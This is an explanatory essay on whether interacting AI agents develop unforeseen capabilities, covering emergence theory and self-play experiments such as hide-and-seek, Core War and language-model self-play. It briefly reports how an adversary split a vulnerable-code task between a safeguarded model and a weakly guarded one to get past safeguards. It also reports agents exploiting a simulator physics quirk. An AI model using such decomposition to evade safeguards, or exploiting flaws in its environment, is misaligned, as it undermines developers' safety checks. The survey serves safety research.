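# Whether interacting AI agents develop unexpected capabilities that matter for safety

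## What emergence means and what counts as an unexpected capability

In the study of interacting AI systems, emergent capabilities are abilities that appear when several systems act on one another and that none of them has, or would have acquired, on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon meet one another in use. Emergent capabilities matter for safety because a developer who tests systems one at a time will not find abilities that only the group has. Researchers disagree about how often such abilities appear and whether they are dangerous. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use the word "emergence" for quite different things.

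### Agents, environments and abilities

An agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings and takes actions in pursuit of a task. A language model that only answers questions barely qualifies, but the same model does qualify when it has a web browser, a code editor and an instruction to repair a program. Hammond and colleagues concede that it isn't always possible to say what separates an "AI agent" from a mere "AI system".

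A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, uses the term for systems that somebody builds for a purpose, such as managing power sources or trading on an exchange. A wider sense is more useful for safety because it also covers agents that nobody designed to work together, such as two rival firms' trading agents that affect one another when they meet on the same exchange.

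An agent's environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or act on. In a computer game, this includes the walls, the objects and the simulated physics. On a company's servers, it includes files, networks and messages from other agents. It also includes things the designers overlooked, such as a password that somebody forgot to delete.

A capability is what a system can do if it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent email, but nearly always refuses, has the capability and a low propensity. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction for groups, between emergent capabilities and emergent goals. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that each have a simple job, such as raising engagement or filtering out unwanted posts, but together push users' political views in one direction.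 The group has acquired a tendency without any bot learning a new skill, so testing what each bot can do would be the wrong way to look for it.

### Weak and strong emergence

The modern discussion of emergence usually starts with the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", published in August 1972. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) recalls his argument that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Anderson accepted that chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but argued that someone who knew those laws perfectly could still not work out chemistry from them.

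In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2002) distinguished strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if those truths are unexpected given the lower-level principles but still deducible in principle. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, which is consciousness.

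Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, is dismissive of strong emergence, which would give wholes causal powers that do not come from anything their parts do. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic", and no thriving branch of science seems to need it. Bedau defines weak emergence more exactly than Chalmers does. The definition applies to a system of many parts, with a rule for how the state of each part changes from one moment to the next and conditions that come from outside (the starting state and any later input). A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step until the property appears. If some formula would give the answer directly, the property is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found the formula yet.

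Loose definitions can hide this difference. Darius and colleagues call a system's behaviour emergent when one cannot deduce or explain it "from the behavior of the single components". Such behaviour need not be emergent in the strong sense, though the definition can sound that way. Knowledge of each component by itself leaves out how the components interact, and adding that knowledge may make the behaviour deducible.

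The safety argument needs only weak emergence. A group of AI agents is software, and its behaviour follows from the models, the surrounding code, the inputs and any random numbers the computer draws. This doesn't answer the developer's question of whether anyone could have worked out, before release, what the group would be able to do.

### Four test cases

Chalmers rejects the definition of an emergent property as one that the whole has and no part does. He considers it far too broad, since file cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, keeps the idea under the name "nominal emergence" but distinguishes the nominally emergent properties that are merely "resultant", meaning easy to predict and explain from the parts. One example is the shape of a circle. No single point has a shape, but anyone who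 knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre knows that together they form a circle.

A termite mound is the standard example of genuine emergence. Hammond and colleagues note that one termite may be incapable of building a mound, yet the colony builds one proficiently. The work depends on interaction, because each termite responds to what others have just done. This counts as emergence on nearly any definition. It very probably passes Bedau's strict test too, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for predicting the result.

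The glider comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell survives if two or three were. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that returns to its own shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. The rule includes nothing about movement and no cell moves, but the glider travels across the grid for ever. Chalmers considers this a textbook case of weak emergence, because gliders follow from the rule but you wouldn't expect them from reading it. Under Bedau's definition, a lone glider is a marginal case, because simulating four steps is enough to predict its whole future. It is harder to predict what a given starting pattern will produce. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino,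 produces gliders and debris and stabilises only after 1103 steps, and Bedau knows of no way to find that out except to run it.

If ten agents each sort a hundred documents an hour, together they sort a thousand. No single agent does that, so the total is nominally emergent, but it is only a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* lists the philosopher William Wimsatt's conditions for such a property: one can swap or regroup the parts, or take the whole apart and reassemble it, without changing the property, and adding parts increases it in proportion. The thousand documents meet every condition. Mere accumulation like this is not emergence, because the total doesn't depend on what the agents do to one another, and anyone who has measured one agent can calculate it by multiplying by ten.

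A majority vote is harder to classify. Suppose three agents each answer a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which makes 78.4 per cent. With eleven voters the figure is about 92 per cent. The group is more reliable than any member, and the gain is not a simple sum. But we can calculate the result before anyone votes, and the voters never interact, so the group's accuracy is resultant, like the circle. If the agents read one another's answers first, their errors are no longer independent, so the calculation no longer applies and the case becomes somewhat more like the termites.

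Real cases can fall between accumulation and emergence. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that paired a strong model with strict safeguards and a weak model with few. An adversary who split the job of writing vulnerable code between them succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent with either model alone. Hammond and colleagues cite this in one place as mere accumulation and in another as a case of emergent agency. Both descriptions are understandable. The pair could do what neither model could reliably do alone, but somebody who knew that the strong model had the skill and the weak one would comply with harmful requests might well have guessed the outcome. A group can therefore have an ability that tests of its members miss, even if that ability is not emergent in Bedau's sense.

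### An attempt to measure it

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to replace such case-by-case verdicts with a measurement. Their tool splits up the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The left side is the number of bits by which knowing both sources reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Redundant information is available from either source alone, and synergistic information only from the two together. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and the outcome is whether the coins match. You can't predict the outcome any better after seeing one coin, but you know it after seeing both, so the coins provide one bit of information, all of it synergistic. Two perfect copies of one agent, by contrast, can supply only redundant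 information. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

The "only if" is important because synergy can appear even in trivial cases. Suppose two independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. Each voter's answer carries about 0.12 bits of information about the right answer, and the two together carry about 0.22 bits. Riedl and Rosas describe a common rule that sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. Under that rule, about 0.10 bits of the voters' information is synergistic, even though the voters have not interacted. Other rules give less synergy, and Riedl and Rosas accept that no single rule is best for every purpose.

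Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the method to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy over time even without special instructions. Synergy counts as emergence on this measure, but neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better only when they had both, with agents that played different roles and worked towards the same target.

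### Emergence with model size

"Emergence" has a second meaning in AI, which concerns single models rather than groups. Wei and colleagues (2022), whom Hammond and colleagues quote, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Critics reply that such jumps can be artefacts of the scoring, a point that Riedl and Rosas repeat. Suppose a test gives credit only for ten correct digits in a row. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time passes about one time in a thousand, and a model at 90 per cent passes about one time in three, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden leap. Resolving this dispute would not settle whether several models together gain abilities.

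### Unexpected to whom?

Emergent behavior is not always surprising. Engineers have built swarms of simple robots, modeled on termites, that put up large structures as intended without a central coordinator. Whether a capability is unexpected depends on the observer's expectations, and philosophers disagree about whether those belong in the definition of emergence. Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property", while Bedau deliberately left the observer's surprise out of his definition. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later philosophical paper, discusses the objection, which it traces to Wilson (2013), that Bedau's notion, too, can only be about what people are able to know.

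Emergence also depends on the observer's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Game of Life. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate the grid exactly and doesn't need the concept of a glider, but one with limited power has to learn which objects tend to appear and how they behave.

In the weakest sense, a capability is unexpected if no designer specified it. This definition is easy to meet, because developers train modern AI systems rather than specifying their abilities one by one. It also includes capabilities that designers foresaw, since a designer can foresee a side effect without wanting it. Darius and colleagues put "intended" and "expected" behaviour in one class, but for questions of safety it is better to keep them apart.

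A capability may also be unexpected in the sense that experts did not predict it. This depends on which experts are meant and when, and good evidence would be a forecast recorded before the capability appeared. Without one, people can easily claim afterwards either that the capability was obvious or that nobody could have foreseen it.

In the strongest sense, a capability is unexpected if nobody, however clever, could have predicted it. Bedau's definition of weak emergence comes close to this. Bedau argues that even a perfect calculator would have to simulate a weakly emergent system to learn what it does. But a developer who can run the system somewhere safe can predict its behaviour by simulating it. The general kind of behaviour may also be clear even when the details are not, and knowing the kind is often enough for safety. In one variant of the Game of Life, for example, a cell is alive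 only if exactly two of its neighbours were alive the step before. From almost any start, a chaotic "slime" of living and dead cells spreads over the whole grid. Bedau notes that only a simulation gives the exact pattern, though anyone who has watched a few runs knows to expect slime.

The safety argument needs something between the first sense and the last: capabilities that nobody can reliably foresee with the methods available before release.

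### Two kinds of case and one argument

Interaction can produce new capabilities in two ways. An agent may learn an individual emergent skill, which nobody rewarded directly, because other agents put pressure on it. For example, agents in a game of hide-and-seek learned to use objects as tools. A set of agents may also have a group capability, meaning they can do something together that no member can do alone. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" only for the group and attribute individual skills to selection pressure. That is a reasonable classification, but both kinds of capability can surprise a developer.

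An agent that learns a skill by interacting with other agents keeps it when it leaves them, so a single-agent evaluation (a test of one agent on its own) can reveal the skill if the testers think to create a situation that calls for it. A group capability disappears when the group breaks up, so no test of a single member can reveal it. Some authors use the term "emergence" too loosely. *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of groups of agents built on large models, defines collective emergence as "qualitatively new abilities that no single agent can achieve", but then counts improvements in coordination that raise performance on a task, even though a higher score may only mean that the group got better at something it could already do.

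The case for concern comes down to three premises:

1. Interacting agents acquire capabilities that nobody specified.
2. Nobody can reliably foresee these capabilities from the rules of the system or from tests of single agents.
3. Some of these capabilities matter for safety.

If all three premises hold, a developer can study the rules, test every agent separately and still release something dangerous without knowing it. But the premises must be true of the same capabilities. The argument fails if the surprising ones are harmless and the dangerous ones are easy to foresee. In February 2025 there was little evidence for the third premise in groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues called discussion of emergence among advanced agents "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no example of collective agency that posed an obvious risk.

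Critics of the argument have two main objections. One is that agents can find only the strategies their environment permits, so whoever controls the environment controls what can emerge. The other is that a group adds computing power but no new ability, so a single agent with the same token budget (the amount of text a language model may read and write on a task) would do as well.

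## How agents that train against each other learn skills nobody asked for

An individual agent can develop unexpected skills even if its goal and the rules of its world stay the same, as long as the agents around it are also learning. Most of the evidence comes from games in which researchers set a simple scoring rule and watched what the agents did to raise their scores. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models, with useful but less surprising results.

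### How an opponent changes the task

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The designers define a reward, a number that depends on the outcome. The agent starts with more or less random actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into what it does) so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designers choose the reward but not the actions, so after millions of attempts the agent may be getting high reward in a way they never thought of.

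A single agent tends to run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go. A player puts black stones on a 19 by 19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and the game becomes Go, which has occupied millions of people for thousands of years. All the extra difficulty comes from the opponent, since the board is the same.

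Agents that train against each other keep learning new skills because the best policy for one agent depends on what the other is doing. When the second agent changes strategy, a different policy would now earn the first agent more, so the learning algorithm starts to shift the first agent towards it. The second agent's strategy is then out of date. The agents create these changes for each other by improving, without a human teacher choosing what comes next. Leibo and colleagues call each change a challenge and the whole sequence an autocurriculum.

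An autocurriculum also helps with exploration, an old problem in reinforcement learning. Agents almost never discover complicated skills by chance, so they normally have to try actions that look worse in the hope of finding something better. When the opponent keeps changing, an agent that always does what currently seems best will still end up in new situations. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

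Self-play is the usual way to train agents against each other. The opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the agent, so it is never too strong or too weak to learn from. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were better. Self-play produced strong backgammon programs in the 1990s and later AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose chess sacrifices surprised human players and influenced professional play.

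But training agents against each other doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to another, so two learners can cycle through the same three strategies forever, relearning each one. The standard remedy is to make each new version play against many old ones as well, so that it loses reward if it forgets how to beat them.

### Sumo wrestlers and goalkeepers

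Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, extended the idea from board games to simulated bodies. They argued that competition can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself", and they kept their environments simple to show it. Two agents, each with a four-legged or human-like body, played one of four games in a three-dimensional world with simulated physics. In Run to Goal, the first to reach the far side won. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tried to get across while the other tried to stop it. Sumo was a wrestling match in a ring, and Kick and Defend was a penalty shoot-out. The winner generally received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000.

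The human-like blocker learned to raise its hand, and the runner learned to duck. The penalty taker learned to feint, moving quickly left and right before the kick. Nobody had rewarded ducking or feinting. In one run of Sumo, the wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked each other over with their heads. In another, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. The rules and the reward were the same in both runs, which matters for anyone who hopes to predict such skills.

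Random movement rarely puts a ball into a goal, so for the first 10 to 15 per cent of training Bansal and colleagues also rewarded the agents for basics such as standing up and moving forward, gradually reducing this hand-made reward to zero. To test whether it explained the agents' skills, they trained other agents that kept receiving it throughout. Those agents lost clearly to the ones that had moved on to pure competition. The wrestlers only stood and shuffled towards the centre of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. The hand-made reward therefore accounts for the basics, but the more elaborate skills seem to come from competition.

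Bansal and colleagues also claimed that self-play provides a natural curriculum, because an opponent of one's own level always sets a task of the right difficulty, but this works only if training is designed to keep the opponents evenly matched. When each agent faced only the latest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. In a tournament between human-like wrestlers, those trained only against the latest version won 25 per cent of their matches, while those trained against versions from the whole later half of training won 63 per cent.

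The skills the wrestlers learned by competing were also useful without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues removed a trained wrestler's opponent and applied a simulated wind, which the wrestler had never encountered. Under the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent. Under the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. A wide gap is not very surprising, because learning to walk is poor preparation for being pushed.

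### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI ran the most famous experiment of this kind two years later. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), teams of one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against teams of one to three seekers. The simulated space had three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that changed between episodes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

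An episode lasted 240 steps. During the preparation phase, which took up the first 40 per cent, the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward. After that, the hiders received 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

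At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to use the preparation phase to build a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. The seekers could no longer win by chasing, and it took them another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp up to the fort and jump in. Within a further 10 million episodes, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the fort.

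Baker and colleagues expected this fourth stage to be the last, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 380 million total episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box across the floor to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it is not on the ground, and if the agent is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. In the sixth stage, the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

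A single agent would have been unlikely to learn these skills, because each became worth learning only once the other side had learned the one before it. Agents had no reason to climb a ramp until their opponents had built a fort, or to lock ramps away until their opponents had climbed one.

The experiment is also good evidence that such skills can be unexpected, not just unspecified. The researchers built this world, including the rule about movement, and still did not foresee what the seekers would do with it. They reported their expectation only afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand, but they had little reason to lie about failing to predict the result.

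In a variant of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and being seen no longer mattered. During the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner, and the team walled them in with boxes. The third hider followed at a distance to leave the other two a way out, then quickly fetched a box to close the trap. Baker and colleagues had hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, and they call this behaviour "completely surprising".

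Hide-and-seek supports the first premise of the argument for concern, that interacting agents acquire capabilities nobody specified. It gives some support to the second, that nobody can reliably foresee those capabilities. It does not support the third, that some of them matter for safety, because nothing the agents learned was dangerous. Baker and colleagues also concede that this environment probably has no seventh stage.

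#### The role of scale

The later stages appeared only when training used enough computing power. The standard set-up took 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames, or 132.3 million episodes, to reach ramp defence. (The rounder episode counts given for the individual stages add up to about 110 million.) Each update used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Batches of 32,000 worked nearly as well per episode, but training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000.

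Other choices made a similar difference. During training, a second network estimated future reward, using information about the whole world, including what was hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to what the agents saw, the agents never got past ramp use with the same computing budget. In a less varied world, with no walls and one agent on each side, only two stages appeared.

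This makes it hard to find out in advance what agents will learn. A developer who first ran a small version of hide-and-seek might have seen only running and chasing and wrongly concluded that the agents would learn nothing more, because the small version would have given no hint of the other skills.

#### Teams

Agents on a team shared rewards, so they also had to learn to work together. Hiders often each brought a box to the building site. To defend against box surfing, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labour and do things that smaller teams cannot.

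That is a modest group capability. Two hiders working separately might be expected to lock up to twice as many boxes as one, so a gain of 25 per cent is less than simple addition would give, although the number of boxes also limits the gain. Extra hiders do save time, which matters because one or two often cannot lock every box before the seekers start to move, and a seeker may need only one loose box to surf. A team that locks every box has a secure fort, even if its members only did the same thing side by side. The trap in the food game is a better example of coordination because the three hiders had different roles.

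#### Would curiosity have done as well?

To test whether agents would eventually learn to use the boxes and ramps without opponents, Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest version, a program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and gives larger rewards for rarer ones.

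The agents' behavior depended on what the program counted. When it counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or counted everything the agents could observe, they moved much less and barely pushed the boxes by comparison. A complicated world contains many trivially new situations, and an agent can collect rewards for them without doing anything interesting. So when agents are rewarded for novelty, someone has to specify which kinds count. Self-play doesn't require this, because the opponent determines which changes to the world matter.

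The comparison has a limit. It measures how far agents and boxes moved, and movement is only a rough stand-in for skill.

#### What the agents took with them

The results were less impressive when Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents' skills transferred to new tasks. They gave the agents five tasks, with some further training on each, and compared them with agents that had learned from curiosity and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting boxes that had gone out of sight.

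The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Even after hundreds of millions of episodes of fort-building, agents learned this slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, and ended up no better. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were hard to reuse because they were tangled up with the rest of what the network had learned. They reset the network's final layer before each test, so the tests measured how quickly an agent could relearn rather than what it could do without further training.

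A skill that works only in the setting where it arose is less likely to cause trouble elsewhere. But a single-agent safety evaluation may also miss it, even when the agent being tested has the skill. These agents could build shelters, but the shelter construction test did not detect this ability.

### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

More recent work replaces simulated bodies with computer code. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which take turns running in one simulated computer and share its memory. Instructions and data are stored in the same way, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code, or its own. The goal is to make opponents crash and be the last warrior running. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to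 stay in the same place.

The method starts with one warrior. In each round, a search looks for a new warrior that does as well as possible against all the earlier champions, and the winner joins the list. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the first candidates and then proposes changes to existing ones, and the simulator scores them. At every step, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of credit. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5. The search also keeps the best warrior of each type, defined by how much memory it touches and how many processes it starts, because a search that kept only the overall leader did much worse. Only the programs evolve, while the language model itself stays the same.

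Kumar and colleagues first tried the search against fixed opponents. A single warrior that the language model wrote without any search beat 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written warriors. They then ran a separate search against each of the 294, and 96 per cent of the human warriors lost to or drew with at least one of the resulting warriors. But these new warriors were specialists, and on average each could beat or draw with only 28 per cent of the human ones.

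In 96 runs of the full method, training against a growing list of opponents made warriors steadily better at dealing with human-written programs they had never faced. One of the best beat 80 per cent of these programs and drew with a few more. Facing ten past champions instead of one also reduced the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 per cent.

Runs that began with quite different warriors drifted towards the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, while the code remained as varied as before. This is not a new skill, but Kumar and colleagues call it "largely unexpected" and compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency is weak and shows up only in the statistics of many runs. One warrior that the researchers single out copies itself and scatters crash instructions through memory, but human players have long known both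 tricks.

The convergence is mildly encouraging for prediction because it suggests that competition may lead to similar behaviour from many starting points. Performance was also partly predictable from a warrior's code, even though a small change to the code can reverse a result in this game. A simple statistical model that used only the code, without running it, accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how well warriors did against the human-written ones.

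Core War programs are harmless because they cannot run outside their simulator. But Kumar and colleagues note that the same loop could search for real security exploits and for defences against them. The skills that emerged would then be the kind that safety evaluations are meant to catch.

### Language models that train on themselves

Self-play can also change a language model's weights. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had each model play both sides of three small games: noughts and crosses, a miniature poker game and a simple negotiation. The models reasoned in words before each move and were rewarded only for the result. After 400 training steps, the researchers tested them on eight sets of problems, mainly in mathematics and science, that had not been part of the training. The average score of a model with four billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training on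 poker alone raised it to 43.4 per cent, while training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7 per cent.

The changing opponent seems to have mattered. Another model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from zero to 62.5 per cent, but its gains in reasoning levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. Under self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older version of itself stayed just above 50 per cent, as one would expect if both sides kept improving.

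Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to habits of reasoning that carry over from the games. They used another model to label the transcripts, and its labels put case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of late games and 71 per cent of mathematical solutions. Expected-value calculation carried over much less, appearing in 78 per cent of games and 28 per cent of solutions. Similar rates do not show that a habit came from the games, and the gains varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B, which already followed instructions well, improved by only 2 points. Although nobody directly rewarded better mathematics, it was not unexpected, because the researchers had chosen the games in the hope of producing it.

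In other experiments, the opponent sets problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent programming tasks and solve them, without any human-written tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out whichever of the three is missing. A computer runs the program to check the answer, and the solver earns a reward if the answer is correct. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved one time in four earns 0.75. This rewards the proposer for finding problems that are hard but not impossible, and for finding harder ones as the solver improves.

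Two models with seven billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only programming. Zhao and colleagues report that, without being asked, the models also began to write step-by-step plans as comments in their code and used trial and error when they had to guess an input. A much larger model had already shown something similar to the planning in comments. A Llama model also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found worrying, which they call an "uh-oh moment". This is relevant to safety, but it concerns what the model tended to write and is not evidence of a new capability.

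Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, added a library of "skills" alongside the proposer and the solver. These skills are written packages of rules, examples and automatic checks that guide the proposer towards valid tasks. A controller revises the packages, discards those that have become too easy and writes new ones, about 20 per round. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

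They tried this on five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. On tests of tool use, where a model must call the right software function in the exact format required, three fairly competent models gained between 2.8 and 6.5 points. A fourth, Ministral 3 8B, rose from 20.7 to 63.6. Its low starting score came mostly from failing to follow the required format, so the jump shouldn't be read as a dramatic new ability. Gains on logic puzzles ranged from 1 to 12 points.

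Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain depends on the proposer and solver improving together. For one model, the full method raised the tool-use score from 60.2 to 66.7. When they froze both the proposer and the copy of the solver that judged difficulty, the score still reached 63.5. So roughly half of the gain came from practice on generated tasks, and the other half from adapting the tasks as the solver improved. They report higher scores on the abilities they set out to improve, but no unexpected skills.

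Perhaps these models already had the skills, and self-play only made them more reliable. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) examined this possibility in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, using models trained by the Absolute Zero method. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With few attempts, the self-play models beat the original models they came from. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems to have mainly taught the models to solve problems in fewer attempts, when they could already solve them given enough tries. This is a much smaller change than learning a new skill such as box surfing, but it still matters for safety, because an attack that works on the first try is more worrying than one that works once in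 several hundred.

Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that this kind of training cannot lead to solutions to which the original model gives zero probability, because it can reinforce only solutions that come up during training. This limits new skills less than it may seem to, since a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability. The hide-and-seek agents began as random networks, for which a successful ride on a box was extremely unlikely. They learned to do it in stages, through forts and ramps, with each stage within reach of the one before. The measurements are better evidence than the theory, but they cover only two small models, with three and seven billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that the gains from their method grew with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion.

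*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) offers a cleaner test because it uses no pretrained model. Two networks start from random values. One writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict what the programs will print. The first is rewarded when the second makes progress. Neither starts with anything learned from human text, so if the second network gets better at predicting natural data, it cannot simply be recovering an earlier ability.

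## Whether the environment limits what can emerge

Hide-and-seek produced six stages of strategy and then nothing new. This suggests an obvious reply to anyone who worries about emergent capabilities: agents can do only what their world allows, and people build that world. The argument has three premises:

(a) The rules of an environment fix its strategy space, which is the set of all ways of behaving that it permits.

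(b) Agents can learn only strategies that the space contains and that the environment rewards.

(c) The designers know the environment.

The view that the environment limits what can emerge, and that designers can therefore foresee it, is clearly right in part. A program whose only actions are chess moves will never learn to steal, however many games it plays.

### Evidence that emergence runs out

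Some of the best evidence that the environment limits what can emerge comes from the researchers who reported the surprising behavior. Baker and colleagues describe the strategy space of hide-and-seek as "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would get past the sixth stage. They also found that simpler worlds produced fewer stages. When the walls varied at random, all six stages appeared, even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages, and games with one agent on each side reached two.

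In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) drew a similar conclusion from a much more crowded world. Up to 128 agents at a time searched a grid of tiles for food and water, attacked one another, and received one point for each time step they survived. The researchers trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put agents from different worlds together. Those trained in more crowded worlds consistently survived longer. On a fixed map, crowding also made agents explore more, and populations with separate neural networks settled in different areas to avoid competing.

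Competition made a difference, but Suarez and colleagues call it "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". They think it unreasonable to expect competition to produce interesting behaviour in a world that doesn't support it, and note by analogy that jungles have more species than deserts. In their own world, agents could only move and attack, so competing for food could not have taught them to plant crops.

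Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies life partly by simulating it, have struggled with this problem for decades. In the simulated world Tierra and the later Avida, small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Standish reports in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that both systems produce a rich variety of organisms at first and then "ultimately peter out". Standish also measured the complexity of Tierra's programs, which is roughly the number of instructions that affect a program's behaviour. The programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526 over a run of six billion executed instructions, but their complexity did not increase. One program from the start of the run scored about 70, while none of the types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions scored above 44.

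The usual explanation is that the organisms quickly exhaust a fairly simple environment. Avida provides some support for this, since its organisms became more complex when researchers added arithmetic tasks and rewarded success with extra processor time. But *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer a system as open-ended as biological evolution, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau.

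Language models run into similar trouble when they train only on problems they invent themselves. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, repeated the Absolute Zero set-up, in which a model sets its own programming tasks. In each round they estimated the tasks' "learnable information", the structure that a model of limited size and computing time can learn and reuse. The amount rose and fell rather than growing steadily. The model became worse at solving tasks, and the tasks it wrote collapsed into a few patterns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model writing, solving and checking tasks with the same pretrained weights, so that no new information enters the loop. Their experiments were small, and they acknowledge that few people have validated the measure.

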